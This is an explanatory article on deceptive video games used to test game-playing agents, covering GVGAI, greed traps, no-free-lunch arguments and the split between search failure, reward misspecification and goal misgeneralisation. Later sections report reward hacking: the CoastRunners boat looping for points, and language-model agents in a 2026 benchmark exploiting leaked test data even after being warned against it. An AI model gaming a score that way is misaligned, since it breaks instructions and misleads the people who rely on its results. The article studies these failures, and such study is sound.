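# Deceptive games: testing whether game-playing agents chase short-term score

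## What a deceptive game is

A deceptive game is a small video game whose designer has arranged the rewards so that pursuing the nearest points leads away from the best overall result. Researchers use such games to test game-playing programs, called agents. Most agents choose their moves by score, which works well enough in ordinary games because collecting points usually goes along with playing well. In a deceptive game it does not, and the points available in the next few moves are only a proxy, an observable quantity that the agent follows in place of the intended goal.

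DeceptiCoins is the simplest example. The player's figure, or avatar, starts near a fork, with one coin close by on the left and more coins farther away on the right. An agent that looks only a few moves ahead goes left and takes the near coin, and a wall closes behind it. The left path still leads to an exit, so the agent wins the game, but it can no longer reach the coins on the right and finishes with a lower score than it could have had.

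### Definition

In *Deceptive Games* (2018), Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues built a suite of deceptive games and ran several dozen existing agents on them. They count a game as deceptive if its designer shaped the reward structure, or some other aspect of the game, to lead the agent away from a globally optimal policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a globally optimal one has the highest expected return, meaning total reward over the whole game. The intention to deceive is the designer's, and a footnote in the paper explains that it describes games as tricking players only to keep the text simple.

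Hiding information from a player or supplying false information would also be deception in the everyday sense, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that it can be very effective. The paper excludes it, however, and its games give the agent access to the full current state and, through a simulator, to the rules. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), which describes training a learning program on four of the games, also excludes outright lying from the definition. This restriction helps identify why an agent fails. If it has all the information it needs and still takes the near coin, the cause is how it makes decisions, whereas a loss to an invisible enemy would reflect missing information.

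This also means that an agent with unlimited computation could not be deceived, because deception in this sense requires an agent that must act before it has examined every possible sequence of actions. An unlimited agent would work out the expected outcome of every sequence from the rules and play the best one. The early coin would not sway it, since it would compare whole games.

Anderson and colleagues make the same point in terms of search algorithms. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and it is admissible if it never overestimates that distance. The path-finding algorithm A* needs an admissible heuristic to guarantee a shortest path. In a deceptive game, the score is an inadmissible heuristic when someone uses it to estimate closeness to optimal play.

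### Limited computation and no free lunch

Real agents can't evaluate every possible sequence of moves. With six actions available at each step, there are about 60 million sequences of ten moves and nearly four quadrillion sequences of twenty, and a game may run for hundreds of moves. An agent that has to choose a move in a fraction of a second can evaluate very few of these sequences and must use them to guess at the rest.

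Every such guess is a shortcut based on an assumption about games. An agent may look only a few moves ahead (its horizon), assuming that early gains are a sign of later ones. It may sample some futures and ignore others, assuming that good plans resemble other good plans. It may treat all objects of one type alike. These assumptions are sensible for most games people make, but a designer who knows which one an agent relies on can build a game where that assumption is false. The argument for deceptive testing requires only one such game per shortcut.

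"Deceptive Games" (2018) supports this claim with a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For example, suppose three boxes stand in a row, each either empty or holding one coin, and a searcher may open two. One searcher opens the first box, then opens the box next to it if it finds a coin and the far box if it doesn't, in effect assuming that coins lie near each other. A second searcher also starts with the first box but then makes the opposite choice. Over all eight possible arrangements, both find one coin on average. The first searcher does better only if clustered arrangements turn up more often than the others, and a designer can defeat it by putting coins in the two end boxes and leaving the middle one empty. A searcher allowed to open all three boxes would find every coin in any arrangement.

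Stated generally, for any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂ that never evaluate the same point twice,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible objective function f on a fixed search space, and P is the probability that the algorithm meets the sequence of values d in its first m evaluations. An intuition due to Culberson, which McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, passes on, is that drawing f at random from all possible functions is the same as drawing each value at random at the moment the algorithm first asks for it. Nothing the algorithm has seen so far can then help it.

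Anderson and colleagues infer from this that, given limited time, making an agent better at one class of search problems makes it worse at others. They also claim, in what they call a counter-intuitive point, that as an agent becomes more sophisticated and better at exploiting the typical properties of its environment, it becomes more susceptible to specific deceptions built on those properties.

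The theorem supports less of this than it may seem to, because gains and losses balance only over particular sets of problems. As Igel and Toussaint summarise in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, algorithms have equal average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling a problem's scores among the possible plans in any way always produces another problem in the set. Practical problem classes are unlikely to meet this condition, and arcade games seem clearly to fail it, since two plans that differ only in the last move usually earn nearly the same score. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes a similar objection to the supervised-learning version of the theorem, which assumes a uniform distribution of inputs that real data are unlikely to follow.

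Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, interprets the theorems more carefully than many who cite them. The uniform distribution over problems is a tool for proving things, and Wolpert denies that the theorems are an argument for assuming it. An algorithm does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it will meet. Choosing an algorithm requires an argument about what the real distribution is, and observing that it is not uniform is not enough. For deceptive games, this implies only that a shortcut suits some games and that its usefulness depends on how common those games are.

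McDermott informally sorts objective functions into "nice" ones that give an algorithm the right hints, deceptive ones with similar structure but misleading hints, and random ones with effectively no structure, which are by far the most numerous. The no free lunch theorem guarantees that any algorithm that beats random search on some problems loses to it on others over the same search space. Those other problems may not matter to anyone, and it may not be possible to turn them into playable games. The theorem also concerns algorithms that see only the values of the points they try, whereas most of the agents in this field can also see where everything on the board is. McDermott also warns that when different algorithms win on different problems in a test suite, researchers sometimes present this as evidence for no free lunch, even though their problem sets are far too small for the theorem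 to apply.

The claim about sophistication is plausible if sophistication means more assumptions, but wrong if it means more computation, since unlimited computation removes deception altogether. Even adding assumptions may not make an agent worse at the games it could already play. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) studies learners that predict the next digit in an endless binary sequence, and quotes an old argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any learning machine, one can construct a regularity it will never pick up, but one can then build a strictly better machine that learns that regularity and everything the old one could. By analogy, there will always be another trap for an improved agent, but its cruder predecessor might have fallen for that trap too. Finding out whether sophisticated agents actually fall for more traps requires running them.

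### GVGAI and the agents that play in it

The suite runs in General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a software framework and competition started in 2014 by founders who wanted to stop entrants from tuning programs to a single game. In *General Video Game AI*, Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier car-racing contest in which the submitted drivers became faster over the years but relied more on engineering specific to that game and less on general methods. GVGAI therefore ranks agents on games that neither they nor their developers have seen.

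That requires a steady supply of new games, and the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul first developed, makes them cheap to write. A VGDL game is a short text file with four blocks, which Perez-Liebana, in *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*, explains through Aliens, a version of Space Invaders:

- The sprite set lists the objects in the game, such as the avatar, the aliens and the missiles, with properties like speed and direction.
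- The interaction set gives the effect of each collision. When the player's missile hits an alien, the alien disappears and the score rises by two.
- The termination set fixes how the game ends. The player wins once no aliens remain and no more can appear, and loses if the avatar is destroyed.
- The level mapping ties characters to sprites, so that a second text file can draw a level as a grid of symbols, with "A" for the avatar and "0" for a piece of the player's defences.

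The interaction set determines how a player earns points, and the termination set determines how the player wins. The language does not require the actions that earn points to help the player win, and a researcher can change either set by editing a few lines.

At every step the agent returns one of at most six actions: left, right, up, down, "use" (to shoot, for instance) or nothing. It has 40 milliseconds to respond. If it takes between 40 and 50, the game carries out no action, and if it takes longer, the agent is disqualified. The agent receives the score, the time step, the positions and types of the visible sprites, and a history of collisions, but never the VGDL text. The 2018 paper says that the agent has the rules, meaning that it has a forward model, a simulator it can query to see what an action would lead to. The agent has to find out by trying actions in the simulator that touching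 a coin is worth a point. In games with an element of chance, each query returns only one of the possible next states.

A planning agent searches with the forward model while it plays and needs no earlier training. A learning agent has no forward model and gradually improves its policy from the rewards it gets over many plays of a game. The learning agent that Bontrager and colleagues tested received only the pixels on the screen, so it did not meet a condition central to the 2018 definition, that the player knows the rules. The game still presents no false information.

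Many of the planning agents use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree with the current state at the root and possible actions as branches. The search starts by walking down the tree, choosing at each fork the branch with the highest value of V + C√(ln N / n), where V is the branch's average result so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and C is a constant that sets how much to favor little-explored branches. It then adds a new state at the end of that walk and runs a rollout from there, playing random moves in the forward model until the game ends or it reaches a fixed depth. It uses the result to update every branch along the way, then begins again. When time runs out, the agent plays the action that looks best. More rollouts give better estimates, but an agent can run few of them in 40 milliseconds. Bontrager and colleagues remark that this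 limit forces traditional planners to be somewhat greedy, and most of these games are designed to trap greedy agents.

The time limit does not fully explain why agents find some games hard. Anderson and colleagues note that GVGAI games have similar numbers of actions and are roughly similar in size, yet agents find some very easy and others nearly impossible, even with considerably more time to think. Different types of agents also struggle with different games. Part of the difficulty must come from how a game is built, and the researchers looked for the cause in the rewards.

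### How the suite arose

The idea of deceptive games came from watching a person play. Anderson (2020) recounts in *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* that a human player went through all the GVGAI games, originally to see how varied they were. The player was sometimes fooled, but quickly learned the trick and did not repeat the mistake. Other games had features that would mislead a program but not a person. Winning a game also did not always mean getting the highest score.

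Butterflies, a game already in the GVGAI library, is a clear example. The player gets two points for each butterfly and wins by catching them all. Catching them immediately earns about 20 to 30 points. A player who guards one cocoon and lets more butterflies emerge from the rest can still win, with 50 or 60 points. The competition ranks wins ahead of score, so taking the quick win does little harm to an agent's ranking.

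Anderson took the idea to Julian Togelius's Game Innovation Lab at New York University and wrote most of the new games, starting with DeceptiCoins. Matthew Stephenson wrote two others, Invest and Flower. While building the games, the group identified three kinds of trap, each aimed at one shortcut. A greed trap offers a small early reward that, once collected, prevents the agent from getting a larger one later, as the coin on the left does in DeceptiCoins. A smoothness trap places a very good strategy among many similar ones that end badly, which defeats agents that judge a direction by sampling what lies that way. Evolutionary algorithms have a related and well-studied weakness. A generality trap sets up a rule that almost always holds but fails in a few decisive cases. In WaferThinMints, the first nine mints the avatar eats are worth a point each, and the tenth kills it.

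## Choosing the goal the test measures

A tester has to define the best result before claiming that a game led an agent away from it. Each GVGAI game reports a score and whether the player has won, and either could define the best result. The competition and the deceptive suite combine these two measures differently, so an agent's play can be correct under only one of their rules.

### Winning and scoring

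Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that the competition ranks entrants on each game first by the share of runs they won, then by score, and then by the length of their games. The top ten on each game receive 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the entrant with the most points across all games wins.

The suite has no single order of priority for all its games. Anderson and colleagues wrote a separate requirement for each one, often a high score as well as a win. In the first level of DeceptiZelda, for example, the agent can safely win by picking up a key and leaving by a nearby door, earning one point for each. A second door is worth ten points but lies beyond a corridor of spiders that kill on contact. The agent passes only if it wins with at least ten points, so it has to risk the corridor.

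Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the value of a win. Suppose a win is worth W points on top of the score, and the agent has a probability p of getting through the corridor alive. The near door yields W + 2. The far door yields p(W + 10) on average, if a death counts as zero and the spiders themselves earn nothing. The far door is therefore better only when

p > (W + 2) / (W + 10).

If only score matters, W is zero and the agent should try the corridor whenever its chance of survival is above 20%. If a win is worth 1,000 points, that chance must be above 99%. The competition ranks agents as if W were so large that no score could make up for a lost game, so any agent that might die in the corridor should take the near door. Entrants play 25 runs of each game, so one death lowers a perfect win rate to 96% and puts the agent behind every rival that won all its runs.

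The agents in the 2018 experiments came from GVGAI competitions, and their developers had good reason to put winning first. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the different ranking method may explain part of the gap between their results and the official standings. The framework does not give agents the requirements for victory, as Perez-Liebana and colleagues note in their 2016 summary, so each developer has to decide how to value everything short of a win. One sample agent favors moves that raise the score and bring the agent closer to other characters and to portals, some of which are exits. Anderson and colleagues describe a simple Monte Carlo tree search in which a rollout returns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both paths in DeceptiCoins end in a win, so such an agent would value them equally, and a left turn would not be evidence of greed.

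The case for demanding a high score is strongest where the extra points don't make a win less likely. The first level of DeceptiCoins has no enemies, so an agent that goes right is as sure to win as one that goes left, and it finishes with more points. The competition's tie-break would also rank it higher, so going left is a mistake under both rules, although an understandable one if the agent's search found the exit on the left and had not yet reached the one on the right. The rules also agree in SisterSaviour, where an agent can kill hostages for quick points but is then too weak to beat the enemies and loses the game. They disagree when the higher score puts the win at risk, as in DeceptiZelda. Anderson and colleagues also treat a preference for winning outright as a greed trap, and use it to explain why most agents fail on the version of WaferThinMints with an exit.

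Ranking agents over several games also requires choosing whether to reward total points or generality. Anderson imagines one agent that earns 25 competition points on each of five games and nothing on the other five, and another that earns 10 on each of the ten. The first wins by 125 to 100, though the second is the more general player.

The tester also has to say whether later points count for less. Many learning agents discount, multiplying a reward by a factor γ for every move they have to wait for it. For example, an agent might have to choose between one coin two moves away and three coins twenty moves away. With γ = 0.9, the single coin is worth 0.81 and the three together 0.36, so going for the near coin is optimal. With γ = 0.999, they are worth about 1.0 and 2.9, so going for the three coins is optimal. An agent built with the lower factor will take the near coin however well it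 searches, so a tester who wants the highest undiscounted total should not call that a search failure.

### Three reasons for following a proxy

Even when the goal is settled, an agent may follow a proxy because it fails to maximise a correct reward, because it successfully maximises an incorrect one, or because it learned a goal in training that only happened to match the reward.

DeceptiCoins is designed to expose agents that fail to maximise the game's score. The score measures exactly what the tester wants, so the reward needs no correction, and the proxy comes from how the agent chooses moves.

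The best-known example of reward misspecification, a fault in the reward itself, is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to their reappearance. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

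The points for targets are a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward the real objective. DeepMind (2020) explains that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a value to every state and gives the agent the change in value when it moves, so a trip that ends where it started earns nothing overall, ignoring discounting. In CoastRunners, every lap of the lagoon earned points, and circling became the optimal policy. By the 2018 definition, the boat was not deceived, because it had found a policy with a very high return.

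The same play can succeed in one test and fail in another. In Butterflies, Anderson and colleagues consider it rational to let the butterflies multiply before catching them. To a tester who wanted the cocoons protected, this would look much more like the behavior of the boat in its lagoon, with the agent letting targets reappear so it can collect more of them.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct and the agent has learned to earn it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and tested it on levels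 with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had apparently learned to go right.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of this failure, because the coin may just be on its route. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that a conventionally trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline meant to show how often an agent gets it in passing. A test that required the coin in only half the levels would have credited the trained agent with seeking it, although the small difference from the baseline may only mean that the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

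Even "go right" may be too simple a description of what the agent learned. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running through it in all 114 cases, so the two had learned different proxies.

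Langosco and colleagues made goal misgeneralisation much rarer by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level.

An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that doesn't match the reward perfectly during training. In Keys and Chests, another game used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earns points for opening chests and spends one key on each. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This could easily be mistaken for the behavior of a greedy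 agent in a deceptive game, but the keys themselves earned no points.

### Telling the failures apart

Langosco and colleagues separate reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by the reward the agent earns. The CoastRunners boat scored highly on the reward it was given, while the CoinRun agent scored poorly once the coin was moved. This criterion does not distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a maximisation failure, since both lead to a low score.

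Watching the agent play may not settle the question either. Langosco and colleagues also tested a statistical method that estimates whether a path more likely came from an agent pursuing some goal or from a device that responds to each observation by a fixed rule. In a small grid world, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The method helps distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, but an agent that walks straight to the near coin in DeceptiCoins would probably also look goal-directed, with that coin as its goal.

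A better approach is to give the agent more search or a longer horizon, leave the reward alone, and see what changes.

| Failure | Score on the reward as written | Expected effect of more search |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation failure | Lower than the agent could have had | The score rises and the failure shrinks |
| Reward misspecification | High | The score rises, and the intended result may get worse |
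| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, low when the levels change | Little benefit if the search serves the learned goal |

Suppose the near coin in DeceptiCoins is three moves to the left and the first coin on the right is twelve moves away. An agent that adds up the points within its horizon has no reason to go right if it looks only eleven moves ahead. As its horizon grows past twelve moves, it counts more of the coins on the right, and eventually they outweigh the coin on the left. In CoastRunners, a longer horizon would only make the value of another lap clearer.

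The tester should vary search depth and the number of rollouts separately. Extra time lets a tree-search agent run more rollouts, but if each stops at the same depth, the agent may only estimate the same near future more precisely. More training is not a reliable substitute for more search. Anderson reports that a learning agent playing Flower, in which a flower is worth more the longer it grows, scored less as training went on, even though the reward was correct. The agent got better at reaching the flowers and so picked them too early.

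Most deceptive games measure failures to maximise the reward, at least in planning agents. The tester sets a high score as the goal, so the reward is correct by definition. Planning agents also have no earlier training in which they could have learned a different goal that happened to match the reward. When they fail, it is probably because their search was limited and they used near-term points or a sample of outcomes as a proxy for the return.

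The exception is an agent whose developer put winning first. More search will help that agent find a safe exit, but it may keep failing the test as long as passing requires a risky high score. If an agent still fails as its horizon grows, the tester should check how it values a win before concluding that it is short-sighted. Learning agents are harder to classify because they can also acquire a different goal in training.

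### When better optimisation makes the result worse

Experiments support the prediction that a stronger agent may do more harm with a bad reward. In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty reward, evaluated them on the true one, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

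The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell sharply at a particular size. One of these involved cars joining a highway from a side road. The true reward measured commuting time, and the faulty one measured average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the highway traffic. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the cars on the side road. Average speed rose because most vehicles were already on the highway, but average commuting time also rose because the stopped cars couldn't continue their trips.

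Pan and colleagues found that the faulty rewards correlated positively with the true rewards in most cases, including some where stronger agents did worse on the true reward. A tester who checks a reward only against the behavior of weak agents could therefore miss the problem.

Some faulty rewards did little harm. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving and avoiding shooting, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their true score also rose, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start. A true score that rises with more optimisation therefore does not prove that the reward is correct. These experiments varied learning agents, mostly by network size, so they are only indirect evidence about deeper search in a planner.

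Recent work finds similar behavior in language models that carry out tasks as agents. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven of them three machine-learning tasks and told them to get the best score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score and failed on a hidden test set. In one task, the value to predict was

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x is a list of 50 measured features, β gives their weights, and bₑ is an offset peculiar to the source of the data, such as a particular user. An honest model can learn the part that depends on x. Because the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could also look up a user's previous values and recover the offset. The hidden test contained only new users, so the lookup was useless there.

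The agents could make real progress in this task without taking the shortcut. Two language models judged the runs and classified 57.1% of them as exploiting a shortcut. The rate varied from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was 82.5% on the task with repeated users and 16.3% on one where the labels were random and there was nothing to learn. In the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median gap between error on hidden and public data was 1.005 for the runs judged to be exploiting a shortcut and 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden results, so this difference shows that their labels were consistent but does not independently confirm them.

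With the basic prompt, exploiting a shortcut is a case of reward misspecification. The agents were told to get a high public score and did so, but the score was a poor measure of whether their models would work on new data. The behaviour is hard to attribute to short-sightedness or ignorance, because for six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as exploiting a shortcut contained signs that the agent had recognised the problem.

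The classification is less clear for the half of the runs in which the prompt warned against leakage, duplicated data and similar shortcuts. That prompt came much closer to stating the real goal, but the rate of exploitation fell by only 6.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro exploited the shortcuts more often than before. An agent that breaks an explicit rule in order to raise its score is no longer following its instructions. The models may have learned in training to pursue whatever score is available, which would be goal misgeneralisation, or they may have given the numerical target more weight than the warning. Prasad and colleagues did not vary the models' training, so we cannot tell from their experiment which explanation is correct.

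Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, examined the effect of further training. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of the intended goal, into text for language models to play. The models earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure, and training them directly on the visible reward widened the gap, as expected with a misspecified reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this pattern partly to the models' initial competence, which led them to settle on locally rewarding strategies before finding safer ones. Where a safer strategy would have earned at least as much visible reward, settling early was also a maximisation failure, and better exploration could have helped.

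## Designing traps for short-sighted agents

A greed trap combines an early reward, a larger later reward, and a step between them that the agent cannot undo. The early reward is the bait. Without the irreversible step, the agent could collect both rewards.

### The irreversible step

In the first level of DeceptiCoins, a wall closes behind the avatar and makes its choice of direction irreversible. Without the wall, the agent could take the near coin on the left, walk back and collect the others, finishing one point ahead of an agent that went straight to the right. If the near coin is three moves away, the detour would add six moves, which doesn't matter if only the final score counts and there is plenty of time. Going left first would then be the best way to play, so it would no longer suggest that the agent is greedy.

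Even without the wall, the level is still a trap, because an agent that uses the exit on the left ends the game without the coins on the right. To make the level harmless, a designer must also remove that exit and allow enough time for the detour.

The harmless version, in which the agent can always turn back, is a useful control. If an agent still never collects the coins on the right, it may be unable to find its way to them, and the bait may have had little to do with its failure in the original level. Another control keeps the wall but removes the near coin. If an agent goes left just as often without the coin, the coin is not the reason it goes left. Bontrager and colleagues point out that an untrained learning agent is very likely to take the short path because the agent starts next to it.

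Irreversible moves can make a game hard even without bait. In Sokoban, the player pushes crates onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran language models on the GVGAI games, including two sets of Sokoban levels with the same rules. Gemini-3-flash won 68% of its runs on the computer-generated levels but only 4% on the human-designed ones. Li and colleagues write that irreversible decisions in the human-designed levels prevented recovery from early mistakes. Those levels also tend to require longer plans, so irreversibility may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer who adds an irreversible step should expect all agents that make mistakes to score lower, whether or not those mistakes come from greed.

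### Setting the distances and rewards

The smaller reward has to lie within the agent's horizon and the larger one beyond it. Testers rarely know exactly how far an agent looks ahead, so it helps to build the same level in several sizes and find the size at which the agent starts to fail. Bontrager and colleagues built three sizes of a DeceptiCoins level in which the path forks, and their learning agent found the better path in the two smaller versions but not in the largest. A person can treat the level as a single choice between left and right, but the agent has to make that choice through a series of individual moves, which gets longer as the level grows.

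Agents that rely on random rollouts may be more short-sighted than the length of those rollouts suggests. Suppose the avatar is in a long corridor and each of the six actions is equally likely, so it moves left a sixth of the time and right a sixth of the time. After n moves, it is typically about √(n/3) squares from where it started, or roughly three squares after thirty moves. A thirty-move rollout would almost never reach a coin twelve squares away. Monte Carlo tree search partly makes up for this by extending its most promising branches, but an empty corridor looks no more promising than any other route until a rollout reaches the coin.

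The rewards also have to make the far path better by the agent's own standard, which depends on how it discounts later points. For illustration, suppose the near path pays 1 point at step 1 and the far path pays 5 points at step 10. With a discount factor γ, the far path is better when

5γ¹⁰ > γ, which means γ > 5^(−1/9) ≈ 0.84.

An agent with γ = 0.99 values the near coin at 0.99 and the far reward at about 4.52. If it takes the near coin anyway, it must have searched too little or, if it is a learning agent, explored too little to discover what the far path was worth. An agent with γ = 0.8 values them at 0.80 and 0.54, so taking the near coin is the right choice given its discount rate.

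More generally, if the early reward is r and a larger reward R arrives d steps after it, the far path is better when γ is above (r/R)^(1/d). At γ = 0.99, five points are worth more than one even if they arrive 160 steps later, which is far beyond what most planning agents can search in 40 milliseconds. The designer can therefore put the larger reward well outside the agent's horizon without making the near coin a reasonable choice.

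### Writing the rules

VGDL sets rewards through a parameter called scoreChange, which a designer attaches to a collision. These three lines come from the listing of Aliens that Perez-Liebana gives:

```
base sam > killBoth scoreChange=1
alien sam > killSprite scoreChange=2
SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
```

In these rules, "sam" is the player's missile and "base" is part of the player's own defences. Under the first rule, hitting a base destroys it and earns one point. The other two lines cover hitting an alien and losing the avatar. A player can earn points by shooting away its own cover, and no rule in the listing rebuilds it. This is at most a weak greed trap, since a skilled player may not need the cover, but it combines an early reward with an irreversible step. Anderson and colleagues say that many games are deceptive to some extent even though nobody designed them to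 be.

A collision in VGDL can also create an object or turn one object into another. A designer could use this to close a path, for example by turning a floor tile into a wall after the avatar crosses it. A separate level file sets the distances, so a tester can vary how far away the coins are independently of how much they are worth.

### DeceptiCoins

The first level has only the fork, the coins and the exits. Each coin is worth one point, and the only way to lose is to run out of time. Anderson adds that the exit square is also worth a point. For the largest of the three forks that Bontrager and colleagues built, Anderson gives the short path's total as two points, which is consistent with one coin plus the exit.

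The other two levels of the 2018 suite add piranhas, which end the game if the avatar touches them. These levels test more than greed. In level 2, the piranhas chase the avatar. Anderson explains that the agent has to lure both of them down one path to clear the other, then reach the exit. It passes if it wins with at least five points. An agent might identify the more valuable path and still get caught, so a failure here is weaker evidence of short-sightedness than a failure in level 1.

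Level 3 has a simple path to the exit and a risky one with many more coins. If the agent collects too many coins, the piranhas block its way out and it loses. It passes if it wins with at least ten points, so it has to take a good share of the coins and then stop.

An agent can fail level 3 by leaving too early or by staying too long, probably for different reasons. A longer horizon should help an agent that stays too long, because it would see the piranhas closing in, whereas an agent that leaves early may just put a high value on winning. The tester can usually tell the two failures apart by recording whether the agent won as well as its score. A win with fewer than ten points means the agent left early, and a loss with many coins suggests it stayed too long.

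Bontrager and colleagues used different levels under the same name. Their levels 2 and 3 are larger versions of the simple fork, with no piranhas, so a result on "DeceptiCoins level 3" can refer to either of two quite different tasks.

### SisterSaviour

SisterSaviour baits the agent with a choice between two immediate rewards. A scorpion chases the avatar around a level that contains three hostages. The agent earns 2 points for killing a hostage by attacking, and 1 point for rescuing one by moving onto the hostage's square. Rescuing all three lets the avatar kill the scorpion, which it must do to win. Killing the scorpion earns a further 14 points according to Anderson and colleagues, or 17 according to Anderson's later account.

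With the lower figure, an agent that rescues all three hostages and defeats the scorpion earns 3 + 14 = 17 points. An agent that kills all three earns 6 and then loses. The avatar gains its power only if it rescues all three, so killing one and rescuing two yields just 4 points, and killing two and rescuing one yields 5.

The first killing is the irreversible step because it makes the scorpion invulnerable for the rest of the game. After that, if only the score matters, the agent should kill the remaining hostages too. A tester can identify the mistake as soon as the first hostage is killed. The final score is less reliable because the scorpion can also kill an agent that is playing correctly. An agent that avoids the trap by rescuing all three hostages but then dies has 3 points, fewer than one that killed them all.

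The trap works because the benefit of a rescue does not appear in the score until much later. The avatar's new power earns no points by itself, so an agent whose search reaches the hostages but not the scorpion's death finds only that killing a hostage scores twice as many points as rescuing one.

Anderson took the idea from BioShock, a 2007 video game in which the player meets genetically modified girls called Little Sisters. In *Game Mechanic Alignment Theory*, Green, Khalifa and colleagues (2021) explain that killing a girl gives the player more of the currency for buying upgrades, while saving her gives less but can bring other benefits and a happier ending. They contrast a player who feels bad about killing the girls with one who cares only about power. This difference in motive would also complicate any comparison between people and programs in SisterSaviour. A person might pass without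 planning ahead, by rescuing the hostages out of reluctance to kill them, whereas an agent that follows the score has no such reason to rescue them.

### Butterflies

In Butterflies, the bait is a quick win from catching every butterfly immediately. According to *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), the butterflies move randomly, a cocoon turns into another butterfly when a butterfly touches it, and the player loses once the butterflies have activated all the cocoons.

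If b butterflies are present at the start and h cocoons open during the game, a player who catches everything, at 2 points each, earns

2(b + h) points.

The player can let all but one of the cocoons open, so h is at most the number of cocoons minus one. At two points per butterfly, the quick win's 20 to 30 points come from 10 to 15 butterflies, and the patient strategy's 50 to 60 points come from 25 to 30. Catching the last butterfly is the irreversible step, because it ends the game while some cocoons are still closed.

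In Butterflies, waiting earns more points because of three rules combined: each butterfly is worth points, cocoons produce more butterflies, and the player loses only when the last cocoon is gone. *AtDelfi* (2018) describes a system that generates tutorials for GVGAI games. Its tutorial for Butterflies covers how to win, lose and score, and its videos show a butterfly multiplying, but the instructions don't mention letting the butterflies multiply to maximise points.

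Waiting is also risky because the player must protect the last cocoon from butterflies that move at random. The 2021 study of human-level learning lists a variant with more cocoons, which increases the possible reward for waiting, and another with faster butterflies, which probably makes waiting more dangerous. If the butterflies are fast enough, the quick win may be the better choice.

A high score in Butterflies may come from slow play as easily as from patience. Green and colleagues had 26 agents play one level 100 times each and compared how often different events occurred. Catching the butterflies ends the game, and Adrienctx, a former competition winner, tried to do this as soon as possible. It therefore caught fewer overall than a basic Monte Carlo tree search agent, which let more cocoons open and scored more points. Green and colleagues think the basic agent probably let more cocoons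 open because it was less efficient at catching butterflies.

To tell a patient agent from a slow one, the tester would have to look at individual moves. A patient agent should sometimes pass up an easy catch that a slow agent would take, especially when only a few butterflies are left and several cocoons are still closed.

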